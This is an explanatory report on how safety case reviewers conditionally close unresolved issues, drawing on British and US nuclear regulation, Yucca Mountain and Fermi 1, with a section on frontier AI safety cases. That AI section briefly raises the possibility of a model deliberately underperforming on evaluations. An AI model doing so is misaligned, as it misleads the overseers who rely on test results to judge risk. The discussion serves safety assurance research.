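# Conditional closure of open issues in safety case reviews for advanced AI systems

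## Safety cases, their reviewers and unresolved issues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The party that wants to build or run the system writes the case, and a reviewer examines it before the work goes ahead. Nuclear operators, armed forces, railways and offshore oil companies have used safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers and developers have been adapting them to the most capable AI models. Reviewers almost always find safety questions that the evidence does not yet answer. One option is conditional closure, in which the reviewer treats a question as settled for now because someone has promised specified information that should settle it.

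*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators had mostly checked compliance with set rules. Under the new approach, they set goals and left operators to show how they met them, on the theory that operators know their own plant best and that written rules lag behind a fast-changing industry. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after accidents at King's Cross and Clapham, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. It is less clear how much the method has improved safety. Habli and colleagues favour it, but they concede that industries adopted it on face validity and that critics see little robust evidence of its effect.

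### A claim, its argument and its evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, rewrote its guidance to inspectors on safety cases in 2026 and announced the change in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The new guide, *Safety cases*, separates claims, arguments and evidence. Its example of a claim is that reactor fuel stays intact, and so contains its radioactive products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate.

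An argument for that claim might be that the fuel sits in sealed metal tubes, called cladding, which hold as long as they stay below a certain temperature, and that none of the anticipated faults makes them that hot. Each step needs evidence. Laboratory tests can show what temperature the cladding withstands. Computer calculations can show how hot it gets in each fault, provided that another report shows that the code predicts real experiments well. Operating records from reactors that already burn the same fuel would also help. Without the argument, a reader has only a stack of test reports and has to guess why anyone ran the tests and whether they are enough.

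*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case, adding objectives and scope to arguments and evidence. The objective sets the required level of safety, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. For the fuel, those conditions would include the type of reactor and the number of years the fuel stays in the core. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must overturn the starting assumption that the system is unsafe with a convincing argument.

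### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the result goes to whoever decides whether to build, license or deploy the system. Three separate parties may fill these roles, or only two, since a regulator often reviews a case and then rules on it. A single company may also fill all three, with one team writing the case, a second reviewing it and the leadership deciding.

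British reviews of new reactor designs spread the roles quite widely. GE Vernova Hitachi submitted its BWRX-300 small reactor to the UK government in December 2022, according to the public summary *GDA step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR*. The government judged the company ready and asked ONR and two environmental regulators to carry out the review, known as Generic Design Assessment (GDA). ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) makes plain that the verdict on a design has no binding legal status. A company that later wants to build the reactor needs a site licence, and then ONR's specific permission to begin construction that bears on nuclear safety. ONR is thus only a reviewer at the first stage and a decision-maker at the later ones. (The process is changing. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* promises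 updated guidance by spring 2027, while ONR's *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations* keeps the existing process valid for projects in progress.)

The applicant owns the safety case throughout. ONR considers that the company with the legal duty for safety owns the case even where suppliers do much of the work, because that company will have to use it to manage the plant. ONR may run its own confirmatory calculations, but it does not accept them as a substitute for the applicant's analysis. If a reviewer finds a gap, the applicant or a later owner of the plant, not the reviewer, must supply the missing information, so much depends on promises to do so.

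### How a review turns doubts into issues

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Suppose the laboratory tested fresh cladding, whereas cladding in a working reactor becomes brittle after years of radiation. The test results may be sound and still fail to support the claim. If the case does not resolve this doubt, the reviewer has an issue, meaning an unanswered safety question.

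In a design assessment, ONR sorts its questions into three tiers. A "regulatory query" is a request for clarification and need not imply that anything is wrong. A "regulatory observation" identifies a potential shortfall that the applicant must do new work to resolve. A "regulatory issue", a narrower use of the word, identifies a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance of the design. ONR can move a question up a tier if the applicant does not deal with it properly. For the upper two tiers, the applicant must submit a resolution plan setting out the work it intends to do, how long that should take and which parts of the safety case will need updating. ONR treats the plan as indicative, since the applicant may later find a different way to reach an acceptable result.

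The cladding question is too broad for one document to settle, so a reviewer would divide it into sub-issues. How much do years of radiation weaken the metal? How hot does old fuel get in each anticipated fault? Does the computer code, which its developers checked against experiments on fresh fuel, still predict well for old fuel? A materials specialist can answer the first and a fault analyst the second, perhaps years apart. ONR does something similar when it attaches several actions to one observation or issue, and it notes that resolving one issue may take work across several of the twenty-two technical topics in a full assessment. Someone still has to check that the separate answers fit together, because weaker metal also lowers the temperature limit that the fault analyst must show the fuel stays below.

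ONR's detailed assessment works by sampling, so the resulting list may leave out problems in parts of the design that no reviewer examined.

### The choices open to a reviewer

Once an issue is on the table and the case does not answer it, a reviewer with full powers has five options.

| Choice | What the reviewer does | In the cladding example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Rejects the case as it stands | The design does not go ahead with this fuel |
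| Wait | Keeps the issue open and withholds a verdict | No verdict until tests on irradiated cladding are complete |
| Close conditionally | Treats the issue as settled for now, relying on promised information | The applicant commits to the tests, and the review moves on |
| Restrict the use | Accepts the case for a narrower use that existing evidence covers | Operators must remove the fuel before it becomes brittle |
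| Accept the doubt | Treats the remaining risk as tolerable and asks for no more information | The record shows the chance of damage and who accepted it |

A reviewer without power to refuse can only recommend one of these choices, and the last choice is not always the reviewer's to make. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, assign it to the "risk owner" or duty holder, who must decide whether to accept the leftover risk or spend more on reducing it. Reviewers can also combine choices, for instance by limiting how long fuel stays in the core until the promised tests are done.

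Conditional closure means treating an issue as settled for now because someone has promised specified information and the reviewer expects that information to settle it. The information must be specified so that the reviewer can later tell whether the promise was kept, and the issue stays open unless someone has undertaken to supply it. If the promise is to run an experiment that could easily go either way, the reviewer still has reason to wait or to restrict the use. The reviewer can reopen the issue if the information turns out badly when it arrives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called this status "closed-pending" in its review of the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository, according to NRC's *List and Status of Key Technical Issues for High-Level Waste Disposal*.

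Other arrangements resemble conditional closure but differ from it. ONR can give a reactor design an interim acceptance while significant issues remain, provided that the applicant has credible plans for resolving them. The interim status applies to the design as a whole, and the issues themselves stay open. ONR will not consider permission for safety-related construction until the applicant or a later licensee has resolved them. ONR's "assessment findings" are closer to conditional closure. These are matters on which ONR considers the general case sufficient but will need further evidence later from the company that builds the plant. That company may not exist when ONR writes the finding, so the finding depends on a future regulatory demand, whereas strict conditional closure would depend on an undertaking from the applicant.

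### Why the choice cannot be put off

Waiting for all the evidence works for some reviews. NRC staff publish interim evaluations "with open items" during a review, and the final report is supposed to have none left. NRC's *U.S. EPR Safety Evaluations with Open Items* lists three parts of the chapter on structures and equipment for the U.S. EPR, a large reactor design, published between April 2010 and December 2011. In August 2020 the NRC was about to finish its technical review of NuScale's small reactor with a final report that had no open items, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020).

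Even that report concerned a design, and much of what a regulator needs to know about a plant becomes available only once the plant exists. ONR describes a typical safety case that develops in stages. In early design, it mostly states intentions and principles. Before construction, it has to cover the detailed design and identify any outstanding confirmatory work. Before operation, it has to show that the plant as built meets the safety criteria, address shortfalls from earlier stages, and list, with a justification, anything that can't yet be demonstrated. The operating case then closes out the remaining commissioning issues.

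Commissioning tests require a built plant, so a reviewer who demanded their results before allowing construction would have to refuse every plant, however safe. Other evidence may be unavailable because it depends on the site, on choices the future operator has not yet made, or on details an equipment supplier has not yet designed. ONR gives all of these as grounds for leaving a matter to a later stage. Its general rule is that applicants should address unresolved issues before moving to the next stage, or justify proceeding and supply a plan for resolving them.

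If reviewers came in later, fewer issues would be left open, but they would be more expensive to resolve. ONR prefers to raise its concerns while the reactor is still being designed, before anyone has poured concrete or manufactured expensive parts. During a long pause between interim acceptance and the resolution of issues, the vendor tends to keep changing the design, and codes and standards change too, so ONR may have to reassess matters it had already settled.

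Refusing a safety case does not remove the hazard when the plant is already operating. ONR expects operators to review their safety cases at least every ten years, and these reviews sometimes show that the operator cannot make an adequate case for the whole of the next period. The operator must then have an adequate case for the time being and a plan for shutting down safely and managing any remaining hazards. A reviewer who cannot stop the work also makes a choice by saying nothing, because the work continues with no record that anyone accepted the risk.

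### Safety cases in frontier AI

Work on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began in 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, two papers from that year, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, supplied the definitions that later reports used. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks. Researchers at the institute then published partial examples, including an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

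Buhl and colleagues sketched an argument of the same kind. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below limits that experts have agreed on. The evidence consists of evaluation results, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much later improvements might raise the model's abilities. The sketch allows for some further training and for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

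Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the institute by early 2025, that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They asked, among other things, whether evaluations bring out everything a model can do and whether a future model might underperform on purpose. Missed capabilities or deliberate underperformance would be a serious defeater for an argument from inability, because either would make the test results less reliable.

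Feakins and colleagues object that most of the AI work they surveyed is limited to whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas in established safety engineering the case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They also found none of the statutory requirements or industry standards that support safety cases in other fields. European Union law requires frontier developers to manage risk, but the use of safety cases remained mostly voluntary in early 2026, and developers wrote their own. Where the same company also reviews the case and decides on release, a conditional closure depends on a promise the company has made to itself, which people outside the company may not know about.

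## Open, closed-pending and closed at Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 90 miles from Las Vegas, the only candidate site for burying the country's spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. To build a repository there, the US Department of Energy (DOE) needed a licence from the NRC, which could refuse it. DOE had to show that the repository would very probably meet health and safety standards for 10,000 years. It did not apply until 2008. NRC staff used the many years before that to work out with DOE what information an application would need, and in the process they conditionally closed most of the questions they had raised.

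### From nine issues to 293 agreements

Under a 1992 agreement between the two agencies, NRC staff could treat an issue as resolved before receiving any application, once they had no further questions about how DOE was addressing it. Ziegler, Gunter and colleagues (2003) describe the process from DOE's side in *U.S. DOE Approach to Address U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Key Technical Issues*. They note that the agencies could resolve an issue without agreeing on it, through a shared record of how their technical positions differed.

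From 1996 the talks concentrated on nine "key technical issues", all about how the repository would behave after DOE had filled and sealed it. They included volcanic activity, earthquakes, groundwater and the life of the waste containers. The NRC divided the nine into 37 sub-issues. In public meetings between August 2000 and September 2001, NRC and DOE staff went through the sub-issues and wrote down what DOE would supply on each. They reached 293 agreements. Nine of these concerned operations before the repository was sealed, so they fell outside the key technical issues. NRC staff then considered five sub-issues closed, 32 closed-pending and none open.

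Most agreements committed DOE to finishing a particular document by a set date or within a set period. Some required DOE only to explain more clearly the work it had already done, while others required new tests.

NRC (2001) summarizes one of these meetings, held in Las Vegas in February 2001, where NRC staff and DOE discussed the open sub-issue of how heat and rock stress would affect the tunnels. Staff asked why DOE was now satisfied with rock data when a 1997 project report had concluded that more were needed. They also questioned how DOE had simulated earthquake shaking. DOE replied that it had checked whether the frequency and pattern of shaking affected the rock bolts that support the tunnels and had found no effect, but it had no documentation for the staff to review. It maintained that the design was robust but agreed to do more analysis and to supply three reports over the next two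 fiscal years. By the end of the three-day meeting, staff had moved the sub-issue from open to closed-pending.

### What each status meant

NRC staff used the same definitions throughout these meetings.

| | Open | Closed-pending | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's questions | DOE has not acceptably addressed them | Staff are confident that DOE's approach, together with its agreement to provide more, acceptably addresses them | DOE's approach and the available information acceptably address them |
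| Missing information | DOE has not agreed to provide it | DOE has agreed to provide it through specified tests, analyses or other work | Staff expect to need none |
| Forecast for the time of DOE's first application | None | Staff will probably need nothing beyond what DOE has provided or agreed to provide | Staff will probably need nothing beyond what is already available |

An issue could be closed only if existing information answered the staff's questions. For a closed-pending issue, DOE's agreement to provide more information counted as part of the answer. An issue was open only if DOE had neither answered the questions nor agreed to supply the missing information, so DOE could get an issue off the open list by agreement alone. The talks could therefore end with no open sub-issues while most of the work remained. By 30 November 2001, DOE had completed 15 of the 293 agreements to the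 NRC's satisfaction, according to *Nuclear Waste* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO).

Closed and closed-pending are both forecasts about what information will be needed, and the NRC qualified both with "likely". Neither means that the repository is safe or that staff accept DOE's conclusions. The stated purpose of the exercise was to make sure that DOE had enough information for the NRC to docket an application (accept it for review). The definition of closed refers to the information needed for "regulatory decision making", but the definition of closed-pending leaves out that phrase. Read literally, closed-pending requires only that the promised information be enough for DOE to apply, though the omission may well be a drafting accident.

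The definition of closed-pending sets no deadline and requires no particular result. If DOE agreed to run a corrosion test, it could fulfill the agreement by submitting the results, good or bad, and the staff would then have to decide what the results meant for the sub-issue.

Even issues listed as closed were only provisionally closed. At the Las Vegas meeting, NRC staff kept a sub-issue about repository seals closed because DOE did not rely on the seals in its safety calculations, though they still wanted information on how DOE would design and build them. Steve Frishman, speaking for the State of Nevada, objected that the staff were relying on a licensing rule that the NRC had only proposed. He wanted them either to leave the sub-issue open under the existing rule or to tie its closure to the proposed one. The staff chose the second option, and the NRC adopted the rule later that year.

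### "Merely a bookkeeping term"

Critics complained that "closed-pending" sounded too final, and NRC staff acknowledged at the Las Vegas meeting that people could infer more progress from the term than there had been. The NRC's Chairman had written two weeks earlier that open, closed-pending and closed were "bookkeeping terms", and the NRC later described closed-pending on its public list of issues as "merely a bookkeeping term". The label did not mean that the staff had prejudged their review of the promised information. Every issue would remain open to further consideration during licensing, and other parties to the proceedings could also raise it again.

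The status therefore bound DOE and the NRC unequally. DOE had agreed to supply specific information, usually by a stated time. The definitions set no penalty for failing to do so, but the NRC regarded the work as essential to an acceptable application and could decline to docket an application that lacked it.

NRC staff had committed to much less. They had told DOE what they expected to need, which helped DOE plan, but they could ask for more if the design changed or new information came in. In Las Vegas, they gave the example of three reports DOE was writing on earthquake design. The staff had no further questions about the two finished reports, but they warned that they would read all three together when the last one arrived and might then have new questions about the first two.

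The NRC was right that its staff had not decided whether the repository would comply with its rules. The NRC's *Integrated Issue Resolution Status Report*, published in 2005, gave the status of the agreements and repeated that the staff had made no determination about compliance. But labelling an issue "closed-pending" was still a technical judgement, because staff could do so only if they had confidence in DOE's approach. The agreements behind the label also soon mattered outside the NRC. Before the Secretary of Energy could recommend the site to the President, the law required him to obtain the NRC's preliminary comments on whether DOE's investigation seemed sufficient for a licence application. The NRC's Chairman supplied them in November 2001. He wrote that significant work remained, but that the agreements "provide the basis for concluding that development of an acceptable license application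 is achievable", as GAO quoted him. The Secretary recommended the site in 2002, when DOE had delivered only a small part of what it had promised.

### One sub-issue from promise to reply

Nuclear criticality is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Spent fuel still contains material that could support one under some conditions, for instance if water leaked into a container. DOE hoped to exclude criticality from its long-term safety calculations as too improbable. It argued that no container would fail in the first 10,000 years unless volcanic activity damaged it.

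The NRC made criticality inside a container a separate sub-issue under the key technical issue on container life. In October 2000, staff listed it as closed-pending based on seven agreements, set out in the NRC's *Summary of the Resolution of the Key Technical Issue*. Between November 2003 and February 2005, DOE sent letters and reports meant to satisfy four of the seven. The NRC responded in 2005 with its *Review of the U.S. Department of Energy's Key Technical Issue Agreement Responses*.

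| Agreement | What DOE promised in October 2000 | What the NRC had by 2005 | NRC's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.01 | Revision 1 of its report on how it would analyse criticality, in January 2001 | Revision 2, sent in November 2003, and an account of how DOE had dealt with 28 earlier open items | Closed |
| 5.03 | A calculation of the probability of criticality within 10,000 years, by 1 November 2000 | A broader analysis of whether criticality could be ruled out, and a study of early container failures, both put online in January 2005 | Closed |
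| 5.04 | A list of reports validating its models, with two geochemical reports due in 2001 and all of them before the application | Three of the eight reports then on the list, but no current geochemical reports and no date for them | Still open |
| 5.05 | An assessment of how radiation from a chain reaction would affect corrosion, with a first version in February 2001 and a final one before the application | The analysis supplied for 5.03, which DOE said made the assessment unnecessary | Closed |

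The other three agreements covered documents about which events DOE could leave out of its calculations, a "what-if" study of an early chain reaction in a failed container, and sensitivity analyses of the most significant cases. DOE had said only that the what-if study and the sensitivity analyses would come before the application. It sent the NRC a report on both in July 2002, and the NRC replied separately that September.

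Agreement 5.03 had changed by the time the NRC ruled on it. DOE analyses from 2001 indicated that faulty heat treatment of the lid welds could make some containers fail early, which undermined the claim that none would. NRC staff commented that DOE no longer had a sufficient basis for excluding criticality. The two agencies rewrote the agreement to require DOE to consider faulty heat treatment and whether condensed water could get into a container. A calculation delivered exactly as promised in 2000 would no longer have been enough, but the sub-issue stayed closed-pending.

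The NRC closed three of the four agreements, though its staff stated that they had not determined whether DOE's methods, data and analyses were technically acceptable. The NRC considered criticality a low risk to waste isolation, so staff made only "high level reviews", which checked whether DOE had described this work fully enough for a technical review. For 5.01, staff found that the revised report generally contained the right type of information. They no longer planned to issue a second formal evaluation of that report, although the first had produced the 28 open items.

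The NRC had even less basis for closing Agreement 5.05. DOE argued that it did not need to study the effects of a chain reaction if it could show that one was too unlikely to matter. This argument holds if the probability analysis is sound, but the NRC had checked only that the analysis contained the type of information a technical reviewer would need. If a later reviewer rejected the analysis, DOE would have to study the effects, and the reason for closing 5.05 would no longer hold.

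The staff were stricter on 5.04. DOE's new analysis assumed that corrosion might breach 10 per cent of the containers. Thin films of water could then form inside, damage the structure that held the fuel in place and let the contents settle into a different arrangement. DOE needed its geochemical models to work out which arrangements were possible. It had supplied or discussed earlier versions of the reports, and the NRC had asked for more information about them in 2002. By 2005 DOE had not sent the revised reports, given a date for them or explained how it would answer the request. The NRC said DOE could instead justify why the information was no longer needed.

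Staff then declared their pre-licensing review of DOE's responses on criticality complete, even though 5.04 was still open. They intended to keep reading DOE's work on the subject to prepare for an application. The light check was a defensible use of staff time because the risk was low and a full technical review was still to come. But someone who saw only the list of agreements would reasonably have thought "closed" meant that the NRC had examined and accepted DOE's answers, when it now covered less than that.

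### Was the project ready?

GAO argued in December 2001 that the Secretary of Energy might be about to recommend the site too early. Once the President recommended it to Congress, DOE would have roughly five to eight months under the law to submit a licence application. DOE's contractor, Bechtel SAIC, had estimated that the remaining technical work, including the 293 agreements, would take until January 2006. GAO advised the Secretary to consider waiting until DOE could meet the legal timetable.

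DOE replied that GAO had misunderstood the law. It said the Secretary could recommend the site if he found it likely to meet the radiation standards, and did not need a finished licence application to do so. The director of DOE's repository office called the work under the agreements an insignificant addition to DOE's earlier work and did not expect it to change the department's assessment of the repository. DOE also accused GAO of giving too little weight to the NRC Chairman's letter, which DOE took to mean that existing data and work under way would probably be sufficient. GAO accepted that the Secretary had the discretion to go ahead but questioned whether using it would be prudent. It also pointed out that the Chairman's favourable comment depended on DOE successfully completing significant additional work.

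When the Las Vegas Sun surveyed the dispute in August 2002, DOE had satisfied 52 of the agreements, and Margaret Chu, who ran its Yucca Mountain programme, said it had not begun to address 160 others. DOE officials considered these loose ends, while Nevada considered them gaps in the research. Outside experts were also divided. Rod McCullum of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade group, thought it unnecessary to pin down every detail because DOE could make adjustments later. Allison Macfarlane, who directed a research project on Yucca Mountain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked why DOE was planning so many studies if it had already decided that the site was acceptable. If the studies could still change the decision, DOE had reason to wait for them, and if they could not, it is hard to see what protection the agreements offered. McCullum's argument works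 only if DOE could still make the adjustments after building the repository, and most observers told the paper that cancelling the project at that stage would be difficult even if serious flaws emerged.

By April 2003 NRC staff considered 77 agreements complete and had asked for more information on another 35. They had therefore found DOE's material insufficient in nearly a third of the 112 cases on which they had reached a view. This does not show that the agreements had asked for too little, because some of the requests may have been for things DOE had promised and left out. Ziegler and colleagues reported that DOE planned to drop some of the remaining work where its own calculations showed the information would make little difference to risk. Managers in both agencies had to approve any change to the technical content of an agreement. In a few cases, tests would continue after DOE had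 applied, and DOE would have to explain why the results available by then were adequate.

A second GAO report, *Yucca Mountain* (2004), examined the quality of DOE's work. DOE's computer model of the repository drew on more than 1,000 data sources, about 60 scientific models and over 400 pieces of software. DOE's own auditors were still finding data they could not trace to a source, and cases where project staff had not followed the procedures for validating models or developing software. Much the same problems had appeared in 1998. These problems mattered for the agreements because DOE could deliver a report on time, with the right contents, and still have based it on unreliable inputs.

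DOE disagreed with GAO's findings and said the problems were in procedure and documentation and did not invalidate its technical work. The NRC agreed with GAO's conclusions but wanted DOE to have some freedom in how it measured improvement. The NRC had just finished its own evaluation and found that the technical support for DOE's models had greatly improved. It also warned that, if DOE carried on as it was, the application might lack enough information to support some of DOE's technical positions. NRC staff might then have to send so many requests for information that they missed the legal deadline for a decision. Three years later, NRC officials were still unsure whether DOE would file a high-quality application, according to GAO's *Yucca Mountain* (2007).

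GAO was right about the timetable. Congress approved the site in July 2002, but DOE did not apply until June 2008, more than two years after the date Bechtel had proposed, which DOE had rejected as too late. The unfinished agreements cannot account for all of that delay, because DOE also had persistent quality problems and faced litigation over the safety standards.

### A favourable evaluation and no licence

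DOE's application ran to 8,600 pages. The law gave the NRC three years to decide on it, or four with an extension, but the Obama administration turned against the project soon after taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal* describes what followed. DOE tried to withdraw the application in 2010, but the NRC's licensing board refused to let it. The NRC suspended the proceeding in 2011, citing a lack of money. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume the proceeding with the roughly $11 million it had left.

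NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the application met the regulations except those on land ownership and water rights. Other federal agencies controlled the land, and Nevada had refused DOE permanent water rights in 2000, before NRC and DOE had finished negotiating their agreements. Neither problem was among the nine key technical issues.

The evaluation is some evidence that DOE eventually assembled the information NRC staff needed. It does not show that the agreements of 2000 and 2001 had identified the right information, because the staff judged a complete application that drew on years of further work. The evaluation also was not a licensing decision, which still required a hearing before the NRC's licensing board and then a review by the Commissioners. In August 2016 the hearing was still suspended, and the NRC had not authorized construction.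 A year later, the NRC still publicly listed all nine key technical issues as closed-pending.

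## When work may go ahead with a safety question unresolved

Marking an issue closed and letting work proceed are independent decisions. At Yucca Mountain, NRC staff conditionally closed most of their issues, but DOE still had no permission to build there. The NRC has also let reactors run while its staff openly described several safety issues as unresolved.

A hold point is a stage of work that may not begin until the reviewer has closed certain named issues. For example, if fuel cladding might become brittle after years of radiation, the builder could still dig foundations while a laboratory tests irradiated cladding, because there is no fuel on the site and bad results would cost only money. Loading the fuel before the results arrive would create a safety risk. If the reviewer makes fuel loading a hold point, it hardly matters whether the list calls the issue open or conditionally closed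 during the digging. Without a hold point, a conditional closure could let the builder load the fuel before the test results arrive.

A hold point sometimes needs to come earlier than the last stage before the danger starts. At a nuclear plant, bad results might call for a larger emergency cooling system, but by the time the fuel arrives, the walls around that system will have been standing for years. An earlier hold point makes the applicant wait longer but leaves it with less to lose if the results are bad.

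### The American test for a construction permit

The traditional American route to a nuclear plant has two steps, a permit to build and then a licence to operate. Section 50.35 of the NRC's regulations covers the first. Under the text FindLaw published as current in January 2025, the NRC may issue a construction permit for an incomplete design if it makes all of the following findings.

| What the NRC must find | What that could mean for the cladding |
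|---|---|
| The applicant has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public | The application identifies the cladding as a barrier and states the temperature it must withstand |
| Any other missing information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety analysis report | The supplier has not yet fixed the exact dimensions of the tubes |
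| Where a safety feature needs research, the applicant has described the feature and will carry out a programme "reasonably designed to resolve" the safety questions | The applicant will test cladding at the temperatures and radiation doses it would meet in the reactor |
| There is reasonable assurance of a satisfactory answer by the latest date the application gives for finishing construction | The tests should take four years and construction seven |
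| There is reasonable assurance that the plant can be built and operated at the site without undue risk to the public | The site and the rest of the design give good grounds to expect a safe plant, even with the tests unfinished |

The NRC must make different findings for ordinary design work and for research. An engineer who has not yet drawn a valve will almost certainly be able to, so the NRC has to find only that the drawing can wait. The result of an experiment is less certain. If a safety feature depends on one, the applicant needs a programme that could settle the question, and the NRC needs grounds to expect a satisfactory result in time.

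Section 50.35 requires more than closed-pending did, because the NRC must predict the outcome of the research as well as whether it will be delivered. The prediction is still loose, because Section 50.35 attaches no probability to "reasonable assurance" and gives no criteria for deciding what can reasonably wait.

A construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the NRC writes it into the permit. The NRC can require regular reports on the research, but it cannot license operation until it has the complete final safety analysis and has found reasonable assurance that running the plant will not endanger the public. The operating licence is therefore the main hold point, and the research is due by the planned end of construction.

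The NRC records its findings in the permit itself. *Construction Permit No. CPPR-145*, for the River Bend plant in Louisiana, begins with a list of them, including one that the owner had described the proposed design. Part 53, a newer and alternative set of NRC licensing rules, repeats the findings on deferred information, research and reasonable assurance almost word for word in the copy that CustomsMobile last checked in May 2026.

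TerraPower, a recent applicant under the two-step route, wants to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In December 2025 NRC staff completed their safety evaluation and found nothing that should prevent a construction permit. TerraPower would still need a separate licence to run the reactor.

### A breeder reactor near Detroit

Opponents of another sodium-cooled reactor challenged the use of an earlier, shorter and vaguer version of Section 50.35, and the dispute ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build a breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. A breeder, then a relatively new type of reactor, makes more fissionable material than it uses, in this case about 1.2 times as much.

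The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, issued a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing. The Court said the Commission's own safety advisers had been "at best noncommittal" about how safe the operating reactor would be. Under the permit's terms, PRDC could not convert it into an operating licence without first submitting a final report that showed reasonable assurance of public safety.

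Three labour unions objected. After long hearings the Commission kept the permit in force, but in 1960 a divided appeals court set it aside, holding that the Commission had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, seven to two.

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, started from the steps Congress had laid down. A company first obtained a construction permit, then built the plant, then applied to operate it. The statute required a definite finding of adequate protection before operation, but it did not specify what the Commission had to find before construction. For that, Brennan turned to Section 50.35, which then allowed a provisional permit if the Commission had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate safely at the site, and was satisfied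 that the missing information would arrive. The section thus provided for a finding based on incomplete information, and Brennan concluded that the Commission could wait for the final design before making a definitive finding.

He thought the Commission had a good practical reason to work this way, because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a seemingly insuperable problem while building the plant. The Commission had followed the same procedure for all nine provisional permits it had issued for developmental power reactors. Congress's atomic energy committee knew about the practice and had never suggested changing it.

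The majority accepted that the Commission had to find reasonable assurance of safe operation before construction began. The dispute was over how sure the Commission had to be. The unions did not deny that substantial evidence supported the finding it made.

The unions' deeper worry was that once PRDC had spent a fortune on the plant, nobody could count on the Commission to ignore the investment when it ruled on safety. Brennan answered that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, as the company and the government both conceded, and that "we cannot assume that the Commission will exceed its powers." PRDC had known from the start that it might lose everything it spent. To operate the plant, it would also need a public report from the Commission's safety advisers and a new safety finding, which the unions could contest in a hearing and then in court. Even a licensed plant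 would reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He read the statute as requiring the safety finding before construction, and he did not believe that a rule against considering money already invested would work. "When millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant," he wrote, and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had feared the same thing in 1954. He proposed an amendment to stop the Commission issuing a construction permit before it had completed the procedures for a licence, but withdrew it when the bill's floor manager told him a permit and a licence were equivalent. Douglas took that exchange as proof that Congress wanted safety settled first. Brennan thought Humphrey meant hearings and other procedures, not what safety finding the Commission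 had to make.

Douglas also noticed wording in the Commission's findings that the majority passed over. The Commission had said that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It had reasonable assurance only that research would establish "whether or not" this reactor could do so, and the answer might be no. The present Section 50.35 requires assurance that the questions will be "satisfactorily resolved", along with a research programme and a deadline. The 1961 version mentioned none of these. If "satisfactorily" means that the answer has to favour the plant, the Commission's statement about the research would probably not be enough today.

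Brennan had the better legal argument, because the regulation plainly provided for two findings of different strength. But Douglas was predicting how officials behave, and a legal ban on considering the investment does not show that his prediction was wrong.

### What happened at Fermi 1

PRDC finished the reactor, which became known as Fermi 1, and started it up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators raised the power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The damage did not spread through the core, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

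The accident had little to do with the main technical doubt of 1956, which came largely from EBR-I, a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho. Part of its core had melted in November 1955 during a test of how stable its power was. Later experiments traced the instability to fuel rods that bent as they heated, which designers could prevent. So research resolved that doubt, much as the Commission had hoped.

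The plate was a different kind of problem, one that a programme to resolve the questions already raised would probably not have found. Designers had added it and several others late in the project to protect the bottom of the vessel if molten fuel fell there, and this precaution against one accident caused another. But the accident does bear on the broader question that the Commission had left open in 1959, whether the reactor could run without a credible chance of a significant release. The evidence on that question is mixed, because fuel melted but the radioactivity stayed inside. The reactor was also running far below full power, which probably limited the damage and supports raising power in stages.

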